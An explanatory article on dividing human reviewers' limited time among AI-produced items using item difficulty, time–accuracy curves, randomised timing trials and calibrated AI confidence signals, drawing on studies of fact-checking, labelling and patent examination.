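# Dividing reviewers' time between items by difficulty and AI confidence

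## The problem: more items than reviewers can study closely

In human review of AI output, people check, correct or label items that an AI system produces, such as sentences, documents, images or code. AI developers use reviewers' judgments to train and test their models, and other organisations rely on reviewers to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. Reviewers often work with an AI assistant that examines each item first and suggests an answer, sometimes with an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

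Reviewers usually have more items than they can study closely. Some items need a glance, others need ten minutes of searching, and for a few, no amount of searching would help. A person or a program has to decide how much time each item gets. Two obvious guides are the item's difficulty and the AI's confidence in its answer, but both are easy to misread.

### A sentence, a verdict and a clock

Suppose a chatbot, explaining to a user why some lakes are green, writes that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. A reviewer must mark that sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI assistant shows her some quotations from the web, a verdict ("accurate") and a confidence score (95%). She can accept the verdict at once, read the quotations, or run her own search. The example follows the fact-checking task that Google DeepMind researchers set in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain,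 Bridgers and colleagues.

Contractors who graded answers from Google's Bard chatbot, some of them sentence by sentence against sources, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which cites Bloomberg. That is more than enough time to check the sentence about algae, but if a sentence sums up a long court ruling, a reviewer may not have time to read the ruling.

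### The capacity constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time one item needs at the required depth, and C is the time budget (the total reviewer minutes available for the batch).

The human audit behind *AgentHop* (2026), a set of test questions about scientific papers, provides a realistic L. The median check took 88 seconds and the mean 97, and one in twenty took more than 228 seconds. Individual reviewers' medians ranged from 56 to 211 seconds.

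Suppose a team has 1,000 such items and 15 hours of reviewer time. At 97 seconds each, reviewing them all would take about 27 hours. The reviewers can spend the full 97 seconds on about 557 items and leave 443 unseen, or they can look at all 1,000 for 54 seconds each.

Now put mistakes into the batch. Say the AI is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 items, and a reviewer who takes the full 97 seconds corrects 80% of the mistakes she meets and never spoils a right answer. If the team picks its 557 items at random, reviewers correct about 45 mistakes and 55 survive. Spreading the time evenly does better only if a reviewer with 54 seconds still catches more than 45% of the mistakes. But suppose the AI's confidence is informative, so that the 443 items with the highest scores hold only 9 of the 100 mistakes. Reviewers who skip those items and study the rest correct about 73 mistakes, and 27 survive. The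 hours are the same. (The 80% and the 9 are invented for the arithmetic. A team has to measure its own.)

Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents of lower average validity. So examiners with less time were also more lenient, which is worse than if they had only made more random mistakes. How far this applies to someone labelling chatbot sentences is an open question.

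Hiring more reviewers helps only to a limited extent. In Naito's model, if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years. This result is theoretical and concerns institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anyone may submit more items. A labelling team with a fixed batch does not face this growth, but it still has to review the batch in the hours it has.

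### Speed, confidence and reliance

People who hurry make more mistakes, which is known as the speed–accuracy trade-off. A reviewer who would spot a wrong date in two minutes may miss it in ten seconds. A time–accuracy curve describes the trade-off for one item by plotting the chance that the final answer is right against the minutes spent. The marginal gain is the extra accuracy from one more minute. If the chance of a right answer is 70% after one minute and 82% after two, the second minute has a marginal gain of 12 percentage points.

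Item difficulty is the chance of getting an item wrong, and it depends on who is answering and how long they spend on it. A sentence about Finnish tax law is easy for a Finnish accountant and nearly impossible for most other people.

AI confidence is the AI's estimate of the probability that its answer to an item is right, such as the 95% beside the sentence about algae. It is useful only to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed share of right answers. An assistant that gives 90% on 200 items is well calibrated at that level if it is right on about 180 of them, and overconfident if it is right on 140. But calibration describes groups of items. A perfectly calibrated assistant that gives 95% on 1,000 items is still wrong on about 50, and reviewers cannot tell from the score which 50 those are.

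Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice when the reviewer would have done better without it. For example, a reviewer over-relies if she would have caught a false date on her own but lets it pass because the assistant marked the sentence accurate. If she would have missed the date anyway, the bad advice made no difference, so counting every wrong verdict that reviewers accepted overstates over-reliance. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting AI advice that is right, as when a reviewer marks a true sentence false even though the assistant has shown her a sound source for it.

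### Three kinds of difficulty

A rule that gives hard items more time is ambiguous, because "hard" can mean three things: the AI often gets the item wrong, the human reviewer finds it difficult, or a longer look makes a right final answer more likely. Only the third is a reason to spend more time on an item.

The made-up items below show how the three come apart.

| Sentence to check | Hard for the AI? | Hard for the reviewer? | Would more time help? | Sensible treatment |
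|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France." | No | No | No | No look |
| "The firm gives refunds for 30 days," when staff know that the rule changed last week | Yes | No | No, a few seconds are enough | Short look |
| "The 40 figures in the annex add up to 4,318." | No | Yes, at a glance | Hardly, since the AI's sum is already right | No look |
| "The ruling overturned the lower court on every count." | Often | Yes | Yes, the reviewer can read the ruling | Long look |
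| "This dose is safe for patients with kidney failure." | Often | Yes, without medical training | Little, for a lay reviewer | Review by a pharmacist |
| "The first poem is better than the second." | Yes | Yes | No | Clearer instructions, or drop the item |

The row about the annex is the least intuitive. Extra review time counts only if it improves the final answer. A person adding up 40 figures does better with more time, but the final answer hardly improves because the AI had it right from the start.

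People confuse the three partly because they overlap. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. For an item x, let b(x) be the chance that the machine makes a mistake, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses a mistake that is there. If the two are independent once the item is fixed, the share of items that end with an uncaught mistake is

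P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over items and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same items. Suppose half the items are easy (b is 2%, t is 10%) and half are hard (b is 18%, t is 50%). The averages are 10% and 30%, and multiplying them suggests 30 uncaught mistakes per 1,000 items. The real figure is 46, and 45 of those sit among the hard items.

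This may be a strong case for moving review time to the hard half, but neither function includes time. Ghanem's t(x) is the miss rate at a given amount of review, and it could stay at 50% however long the checker looks. On the time–accuracy curve, a difficult item has low accuracy, while an improvable item has a steep slope. Suppose reviewers are 60% accurate on each of two items after one minute. If accuracy reaches 90% on the first after three minutes but stays at 60% on the second, all the extra time should go to the first.

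Flat curves are not rare. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched for wrong labels in the test sets that developers use to compare models, and found a group of items with no stable single best answer. Some had duplicate options, some had answers that depended on a convention, and some paired responses of nearly equal quality. A larger example comes from *HLE-Verified* (2026), in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues re-checked all 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a very hard test for AI models. They passed 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, using two independent expert teams and a final round of expert judgment. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because settling them would have required an outside authority, unusual assumptions or specialist knowledge that the team lacked, or because experts disagreed. The 1,143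 repairs show that slow work can help, but that work added people as well as time, so we cannot tell from it what extra time alone would have achieved.

### The choices, and who makes them

Each item can be handled in four basic ways. It can go through without human review. It can get a short look, enough to catch what a competent person sees at once, or a long look, with time to open sources and reason. It can also be escalated, which means sent to a second review by someone slower or more expert. A fast-tracked item is one that gets little or no human time because the AI is confident.

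A short look is useful only for items that can be judged quickly. One of Ghanem's conditions for effective oversight is that the decision window be longer than the time a competent reviewer needs. Where the window is shorter, the honest course is to let the machine act within limits that a person has set in advance, and to stop listing the item as reviewed. The condition is less strict than it sounds when applied item by item, because many items need only a few seconds.

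Giving a reviewer more time and adding a second reviewer solve different problems. More time helps a reviewer who is able to find the answer but hasn't finished. A second reviewer helps when the first lacks the knowledge, or has settled on a mistake and would only defend it for longer. Escalating an item to a second reviewer also takes time that could go to longer first reviews of other items. If someone has estimated the marginal gains, a formula for dividing minutes can be used to compare these options.

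Under self-pacing, reviewers decide how long to spend on each item. Alternatively, the system can fast-track some items and set time limits on the rest. A time limit that depends on the item, or on what has been learned about it so far, is an adaptive deadline. For example, a reviewer might get 30 seconds for the sentence about algae, and four more minutes if they find that two sources conflict.

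The system and the reviewer each have information the other lacks. The system has the AI's confidence in each item before anyone opens it, and can compare items across the whole batch. A reviewer may find, half a minute into an item, that the cited page does not exist. Even when reviewers fully control their own pace, the system still determines which items they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight in general depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent people is not enough. The study did not test how well reviewers performed on the outputs that reached them.

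### Human judgments as the reference

In AI development, the reviewer's answer often becomes the standard for judging or training a model. An error made in a hurried check can therefore do damage beyond the item reviewed, unlike in most trades.

For testing, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Let θ be a model's true accuracy, s the share of its right answers that human checkers mark right, and α the share of its wrong answers that they mark right by mistake. The accuracy that the test reports is then

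r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

With s at 95% and α at 20%, a model that is actually right 90% of the time scores 87.5%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 91.25%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 5 points to 3.75. Checking more items at the same speed makes the scores more precise but doesn't correct this bias. If the team knows s and α, it can calculate θ from the score, but it has to review at least some items carefully to learn them.

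Random reviewing errors partly cancel out over many training examples, so noisy preference pairs may be usable as training data and still make poor test questions. Systematic errors do not cancel out, so if hurried reviewers keep approving fluent but false sentences, the developer trains the model to write more of them.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues had about 13,000 candidate questions to review, at three to five minutes per review. They did not expect reviewers to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Even at that limit, one pass through the questions would take nearly 1,100 hours. Later checks found expert disagreement of 15.4%, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The five-minute limit may not be the main cause, since questions at the edge of expert knowledge are hard to check at any speed. When Zhai and colleagues ran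 eight models on the original and corrected versions, average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected one. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, it was 30 to 40 points higher.

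## Measuring what extra review time buys

Phan and colleagues gave their reviewers up to five minutes per question. Whether ten minutes would have been worth the extra time depends on the slope of the time–accuracy curve at five minutes, which can't be estimated from accuracy at a single time limit. To divide review time among classes of items, a team needs to measure accuracy at a few time limits for each class. A class is any group of items the team can identify before review starts, such as sentences that summarize a court ruling or figures copied from a table.

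### Evidence accumulation

Psychologists often model a quick decision as evidence accumulation. A person takes in many small, unreliable pieces of evidence, keeps a running total of which way they point, and answers when the total is large enough. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) describe the three parameters of a common version, the drift-diffusion model, in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*. The drift rate is the speed at which useful evidence builds up. The boundary separation is how much evidence the person wants before answering. A cautious person wants more, and so answers more slowly and makes fewer mistakes. The non-decision time covers perceiving the item and pressing the key.

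A hard item has a low drift rate, but the rate also depends on the person and the setting. Kloft and colleagues asked 64 people to tell similar letters apart and falsely told them that an AI was adjusting the task in some rounds. According to the fitted model, participants gathered evidence faster in those rounds.

### The simplest curve

Under a time limit the clock decides when the reviewer stops, and the mathematics gets easier. Take a question with two possible answers. Suppose that the evidence from one minute points towards the right answer by μ on average, with a random scatter of standard deviation σ, and that each minute's scatter is independent of the last. After t minutes the total has mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. If the reviewer goes with the sign of the total, the chance of a right answer is

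P(t) = Φ(d√t), with d = μ/σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d measures how clear the evidence is. With no time at all, the reviewer is tossing a coin. The marginal gain is the slope of this curve,

P′(t) = d·φ(d√t) / (2√t)

where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. At a fixed t, a larger d raises the first factor and shrinks the second. The slope is greatest where 1 − d²t = 0, that is, at d = 1/√t. The reviewer is then right 84% of the time, whatever t is. Items that are much clearer or much murkier gain less.

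| Clarity of evidence, d | Accuracy after 1 minute | Marginal gain at 1 minute | Gain over the whole second minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (nearly impossible) | 57.9% | 3.9 points per minute | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | 12.1 points per minute | 8.0 points |
| 3 (very easy) | 99.9% | 0.7 points per minute | 0.1 points |

Which items gain most from an extra minute depends on how long reviewers have already spent on them. After four minutes, items with d = 0.5 gain the most from a fifth, and an item with d = 0.2 now gains more (1.7 points) than an item with d = 1 (1.0 points).

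Average accuracy is a poor guide to the marginal gain from more review time. If half the items in a class have d = 0.2 and the other half have d = 3, reviewers get 79% right after one minute, and the average marginal gain is 2.3 points. If every item has d = 0.8, accuracy is also 79%, but the marginal gain is 11.6 points. A team that measured accuracy at only one time limit could not tell these classes apart.

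All of this describes a reviewer working unaided. AI advice changes the curve, and the calculation of minutes has to allow for that.

### Why logged times cannot supply the curve

Labelling software can record how long each answer took, but plotting accuracy against those times does not show what an extra minute would do, because people choose to spend longer on some items than on others. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, distinguish response times that people choose from time constraints that an experimenter imposes. Chosen times are still useful for studying how people decide.

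The drift-diffusion model shows how misleading the plot can be. If a reviewer stops as soon as the running total reaches b (in units of σ) in either direction, she is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2db)) and takes (b/d)·tanh(db) minutes on average. With b = 1.5, she spends an average of 1.4 minutes on items with d = 1 and gets 95% of them right. On items with d = 0.2, she spends an average of 2.2 minutes and gets 65% right. In the log, slow answers look 30 points worse than fast ones. But the extra time did no harm, since she would have got only 58% of the hard items right if she had been stopped after one minute.

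Real logs are just as confusing, and the same log can suggest that extra time has no effect, does harm or helps. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures, presented as an AI's, against ten tables from company reports. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, and a worker's total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). Tables with longer average times had slightly lower accuracy, once the two tables with by far the lowest accuracy were left out. But in a regression that controlled for the workers' attitudes and backgrounds, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer of the AI's mistakes, though they also "corrected" more figures that were right.

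In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), a test with 165 users, fast answers were close to chance and slower ones were more accurate. Perhaps the slower answers came mostly from people who were trying. Speed also varies between people for reasons unrelated to care. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators' median times for comparing two short stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. A check on an unusually fast annotator found no sign that the speed had distorted the results.

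### A randomised timing trial

The remedy is to assign review time at random. The team collects items with known answers, preferably ones that experts took their time to settle. Software then draws a time limit for each pairing of reviewer and item, such as 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or four minutes. The reviewer sees the limit, works until it expires, and must then answer. No reviewer sees the same item twice.

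Three details matter for the result.

- The team should compare answers by the limit it assigned, and ignore how long reviewers actually took. Those who finish early do so mostly on items they find easy, which would bring back the problem with logs.
- Reviewers should know the limit in advance if they will know it in real work. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that people under time pressure take in less information, take it in faster, and consider fewer features of each option. Someone who expects 30 seconds works differently from someone whom the software interrupts after 30 seconds.
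- Items where the AI is right and items where it is wrong need separate curves, since extra time can expose mistakes and also create false alarms.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran a very large trial of this kind for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. Visitors to a public website judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. After the first five pictures, the site randomly showed each one for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or without a time limit. Accuracy on AI-generated pictures was 72% at 1 second, 77% at 5, 80% at 10 and 82% at 20. Accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% at 1 second to 77% at 5 and then levelled off. Extra time apparently helped people find faults in AI-generated pictures, but after a few seconds it no longer helped them recognize real photographs.

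The simple curve fits these numbers badly. If d is set so that accuracy is 72% at 1 second, the formula predicts 90% at 5 seconds and over 99% at 20. One likely reason for the poor fit is that the pictures differed greatly in difficulty, and averaging over easy and hard pictures flattens the curve. Another is that first impressions misled people. On one picture, accuracy rose from 27% at 1 second to 70% at 20 seconds, which no constant d can produce because Φ(d√t) never crosses 50%. A team with trial data should therefore use the measured accuracies, joined by straight lines, and keep the formula for planning.

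The formula helps in choosing time limits for a trial. Under Φ(d√t), doubling the time adds at most 8.3 percentage points, whatever the item and the starting time, while quadrupling it can add up to 16. A trial that compares one minute with four is therefore much more likely to detect a difference than a trial that compares one minute with two.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each limit needs about

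n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, if the answers are independent. They are not quite independent, because one person's answers resemble each other. Beck and colleagues planned for this with a design effect of 1.25, meaning 25% more answers, which they estimated from earlier labelling of similar tables. With that allowance, telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,560 answers per limit, and telling 70% from 80% takes about 363. The answers must also cover many different items, or the team learns only about the few that it happened to pick.

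With the four limits above, the 5-point trial needs 6,240 answers and up to 195 hours of reviewing for one class. The 10-point trial needs about 45 hours. The team in the earlier example had 15 hours for its whole batch, so a trial makes sense only for work that recurs. For a single batch, a team probably has time for only a rough comparison of two widely spaced limits.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

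The strongest field evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which sets the hours for each application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Naito cites *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), which studies what happens when examiners are promoted and get less time per application. In artificial intelligence, the time falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners do not simply get better inventions.

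Across more than a million applications, examiners' grant rates were 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7 when each examiner was compared with themselves. Adjusting for years of experience cuts the difference to 10.3 points. The timing supports the idea that examiners' hours affect grant rates, because the rates jumped at a promotion and eventually drifted down again if the examiner stayed at the new grade.

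The errors lean towards granting because an examiner who cannot give a reason for refusal must grant the patent. Refusing an invention as obvious takes especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents, and obviousness fell by 5 percentage points as a share of all grounds for rejection between the two grades. GS-14 examiners also supplied a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted. Among patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application, the share that both offices allowed was 7 percentage points lower for GS-14 examiners. For reviewers of AI output, the default is often to accept the AI's answer, and a hurried reviewer may likewise fall back on it.

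The last two promotions bring less supervision as well as a change in hours, so grant rates may rise because senior examiners are making less effort. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, and that among refusals, the kind that takes longest fell most.

Their follow-up on drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), strengthens the case. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10–15%. For "secondary" patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug, a promotion lowered the share that the European office also allowed by 9.7 points. The drop was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, for patents on the active ingredient, which examiners can check with good search tools and clearer rules. In 2010 the US office gave every examiner two more hours per application without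 promoting anyone. The European office then allowed a larger share of the secondary patents, but the share of active-ingredient patents it allowed did not change.

European approval is an imperfect measure of quality, and the professionals in these studies lost hours of review time, whereas labellers would lose seconds. Still, the studies show that reducing review time can change verdicts in real work. In the second study, the harm was concentrated in one class of item, which is a good reason to measure classes separately.

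### Short enforced pauses

*Pause before action* (Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda, 2025) tested much shorter waits. Participants saw a grid of black and white tiles and judged whether more than half were black. They were randomly assigned to one of three groups, in which the answer buttons appeared immediately, after 1 second or after 2.5 seconds. The grid stayed visible throughout. The analysis covered 120 people, with 360 questions each.

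| Wait before answering | Accuracy, hard grids | Accuracy, easy grids | Irritation with the wait (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 91.1% | Not asked |
| 1 second | 75.2% | 99.0% | 29 |
| 2.5 seconds | 77.5% | 99.3% | 42 |

Accuracy was highest with a 2.5-second wait, although the differences from the 1-second wait were small enough to be chance. The researchers conclude that an intermediate wait, about 1 second, is best, but this optimum appears only once irritation is weighed along with accuracy. In their computer simulation, too, the early peak comes from subtracting a penalty that rises steadily with time, and its position depends on how large a penalty they assumed.

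They also point out that, within each group, the answers people chose to spend longer on were generally less accurate, even though longer assigned waits went with better answers. This is another example of how logged times can mislead.

The first second added about 8 points on both easy and hard grids. The simple curve does not predict equal gains, so the pause may have worked partly by stopping careless clicks. If the gain carries over to labelling, it is well worth the time, since one extra second on each of 1,000 items adds only 17 minutes. But the experiment covered a single visual task with no AI advice. In experiments with AI advice and 10 to 25 seconds per decision, Rastogi and colleagues found that people with less time anchored more on the AI's suggestion.

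### Where the simple curve fails

Φ(d√t) assumes that evidence accumulates at a steady rate, but looking things up often yields nothing until the answer appears. A reviewer who opens a court ruling may learn nothing for three minutes and then find the sentence that settles the question. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts that sometimes contained a wrong figure. The model corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing it. In all 16 reviews where it let an error through, it had never looked at such a line. For items like these, the curve is a step. Its slope just before the step is zero, so a rule that ends the review when progress stops would end it too early, and a time limit that expires during the search wastes all the time already spent. A human reviewer might be less consistent than the model and overlook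 the line even with the page open.

The formula also goes wrong when reviewers lack the relevant knowledge. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. On a question with two possible answers, accuracy below 50% means that the evidence, as the reviewer reads it, favors the wrong answer. In the formula, d is then negative, and more time makes the answer worse. A short lesson on the rules might improve accuracy on such items more than any amount of extra review time.

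Fatigue should lower reviewers' d late in a session, though the evidence is thin. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked judges which of two texts a human had written, and found practically the same pattern of choices in the early, middle and late parts of their sessions. Beck and colleagues' workers spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but the same three tables always came first, so the tables themselves may explain the difference. Neither result is much of a guide to the sixth hour of a working day. A timing trial can address both problems with little extra effort by shuffling the order of items and time limits and running for as long as a normal shift.

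Finally, some questions have no settled answer against which to measure accuracy. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of research papers. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, partly because most criticisms were, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was, using a three-level scale. If a team treated one scientist's significance ratings as the known answers, another equally good scientist would score about 60%, and a trial would show accuracy staying near that level as review time increased, even if both had thought hard. Before running a trial, a team can have two experts answer a sample of the items without a time limit and leave out any class of items on which they keep disagreeing.

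## Choosing a signal that an item needs more time

Even after a timing trial, someone has to decide, before reviewers open a new batch, which items need more time. That requires a signal, which is a number or label that software or staff can attach to each item. AI confidence is the usual choice and can be obtained in several ways. Other signals come from comparing models, from reviewers' past mistakes and from the harm a wrong answer would do.

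A signal can put items in a useful order even if its numbers are badly wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The researchers then removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 (10.3%). Even so, when a solved problem is paired at random with an unsolved one, the solved one has the higher stated probability 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for an uninformative score. Four of the nine solved problems were among the 17 that the model had rated at 75% or more.

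A good ranking is enough to decide which items reviewers open first, but calculating minutes per item also requires realistic probabilities. A team can often correct these probabilities by checking a sample with known answers and replacing each score with the share of right answers observed at similar scores. In the data from Khaitan and colleagues, a stated confidence of 70–79% would become 18%, and 80–89% would become 38%, though these bands contained only 17 and 8 problems.

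### Probabilities from inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the model gives its verdict, software can compare the probabilities of "accurate" and "inaccurate". This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a neural network rescales its raw outputs to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't ensure that they are calibrated. If the model has already written out its reasoning, it may also assign its verdict a probability near 1 given that text, even if the reasoning is shaky.

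Access to token probabilities is a more basic problem. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never offered them for its Claude models and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

Where a team does have the probabilities, it can turn them into prediction sets. Using items with known answers, software records the probability the model gave to each right answer and finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities exceed. For a new item, it lists every answer whose probability is above the cut-off. An item with four answers on its list looks more uncertain than an item with one. Hullman and colleagues stress that the lists include the right answer 90% of the time only on average, so they may miss it much more often on some kinds of item than on others. When there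 are only two possible answers, the list adds little to a plain threshold on the probability.

### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 when it answers. This takes one run and works with any model, but the quality of the ratings varies a great deal.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among the newest. Nor was the most accurate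 model the best calibrated, though the difference at the top was tiny. A team therefore has to measure the model it uses, and measure it again after an upgrade.

The wording of the request also affects how closely a model's confidence matches outcomes. Across nine fact-checking tasks, Hsiao measured the average gap between the two. With a standard prompt, it was 12.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hsiao then told the models that they had been consistently overconfident, and had them argue for both verdicts before choosing. The gaps fell to 9.1, 8.1 and 11.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, which is easy to add and did not reduce accuracy for models from late 2025 onwards. Older models lost almost two points of accuracy under the full prompt.

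Hsiao also compared stated confidence with scores computed from token probabilities, using the OpenAI models that still supply them. As the task became more subjective, agreement with expert ratings held up better for the token-based scores on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for stated confidence on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The older advice to prefer token probabilities may no longer hold, although this comparison covers only one company's models and one set of news summaries.

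A model's confidence scores can also be so uniformly high that they barely help reviewers choose which answers to check. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on 118 of its 123 answers, and 81% of those were right. Reviewers who checked only the answers below 90 would have seen 4 of its 26 mistakes. The scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. Of its 118 answers with a numerical score, 37 were below 90, and these included 14 of the 23 mistakes. The sample is small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, so the exact counts are uncertain.

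### Repeated samples and second models

Software can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times per sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors, and took the majority verdict of the rest. They measured AI confidence as the share of those remaining runs that gave the majority verdict. It could not fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts.

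This takes 50 runs per sentence, while stated confidence takes one, and the result is still noisy. On average, only 33 runs per sentence passed the format check, which gives a share near 62% a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the model would give the majority verdict 70% of the time in the long run, about one sentence in six would still have a share of 62% or lower by chance.

A larger problem is that agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct. If every run finds the same outdated web page, all 50 can agree on a false verdict.

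A different model may avoid that mistake, so disagreement between models is another possible signal. Checking for it takes at least one extra run per item and a way to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But models often fail on the same items. In the test by Sánchez, the average correlation between models from different companies in which questions they answered correctly was 0.43, or 0.21 under a provisional regrading. Of the questions that at least one of the six models failed, 47% were failed by a majority under the original grading and 14% under the new one.

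*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that two review procedures can agree on many wrong answers. Two procedures for reviewing AI-written reports on electricity forecasts gave different answers on 5 of 48 reports. Rechecking those five showed that the procedures were equally accurate. Rechecking all 48 showed that each was right on eight, so at least 35 of the 43 answers on which they agreed were wrong. The AI reviewers in this study read the original answer before giving their own, which may have made agreement more likely. A team that wants disagreement to be informative should have the second model answer without seeing the first one's work.

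### Past human mistakes and stakes

A team with records of past reviews can train a model to predict which items reviewers will get wrong, using features such as topic, length and source. Running the model takes few resources, but most of the effort goes into the training data, because someone has to establish the right answers to the past items.

Such a predictor goes out of date as reviewers learn. Jain and colleagues note that standard methods for deciding when to hand an item to a person treat human skill as fixed. In their study, the accuracy of individual raters without AI help rose from 67.3% to 74.1% between two waves on the same set of uncertain sentences. If the team has run a timing trial, it can instead train the predictor on the difference between short and long reviews to estimate the marginal gain directly.

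The stakes of an item are the harm done if a wrong answer goes through. Staff can score them by category in an afternoon, for example 20 for a sentence about drug doses and 1 for a sentence about film trivia. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor examining a photograph of a patient's skin. Psoriasis may be more likely than melanoma, but missing a melanoma would do so much more harm that the doctor may be right to follow up as if the patient had one.

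Stakes alone are a poor signal because they don't indicate whether a longer look would help. They belong in the calculation as a multiplier on the accuracy gained per minute. With the weights above, a minute that adds 1 percentage point of accuracy on a dosage sentence is worth 20 units, while a minute that adds 10 points on film trivia is worth 10. The weights stop being useful if every department marks its own items as critical.

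### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested agreement among samples on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Bard gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. For the AI, the researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to search the web, pick out quotations and reach a verdict. In the first wave, 475 online workers, not selected for fact-checking skill, rated the sentences without AI help.

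The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters on 75.1%. The raters' majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same wave.) But on the 280 sentences where AI confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the raters' majority vote on those 280 and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, a small but statistically significant improvement over the AI alone.

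The ratings also took a lot of time. The raters got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did. At the wave's average pace of 25.2 ratings an hour, giving each sentence 5.5 ratings takes about 61 hours, or about two hours for each extra right answer.

The other 1,638 sentences still contained about 125 AI mistakes, slightly more than the 111 in the flagged ones. The signal was useful because mistakes were five times as common among flagged sentences (40% against 8%), but it missed more than half of all mistakes, so there is reason to audit some confident items too.

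The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds with the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences, so part of the gain may be luck. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which suggests the result does not depend on the exact number. A team should still choose its threshold on one sample and measure the result on another.

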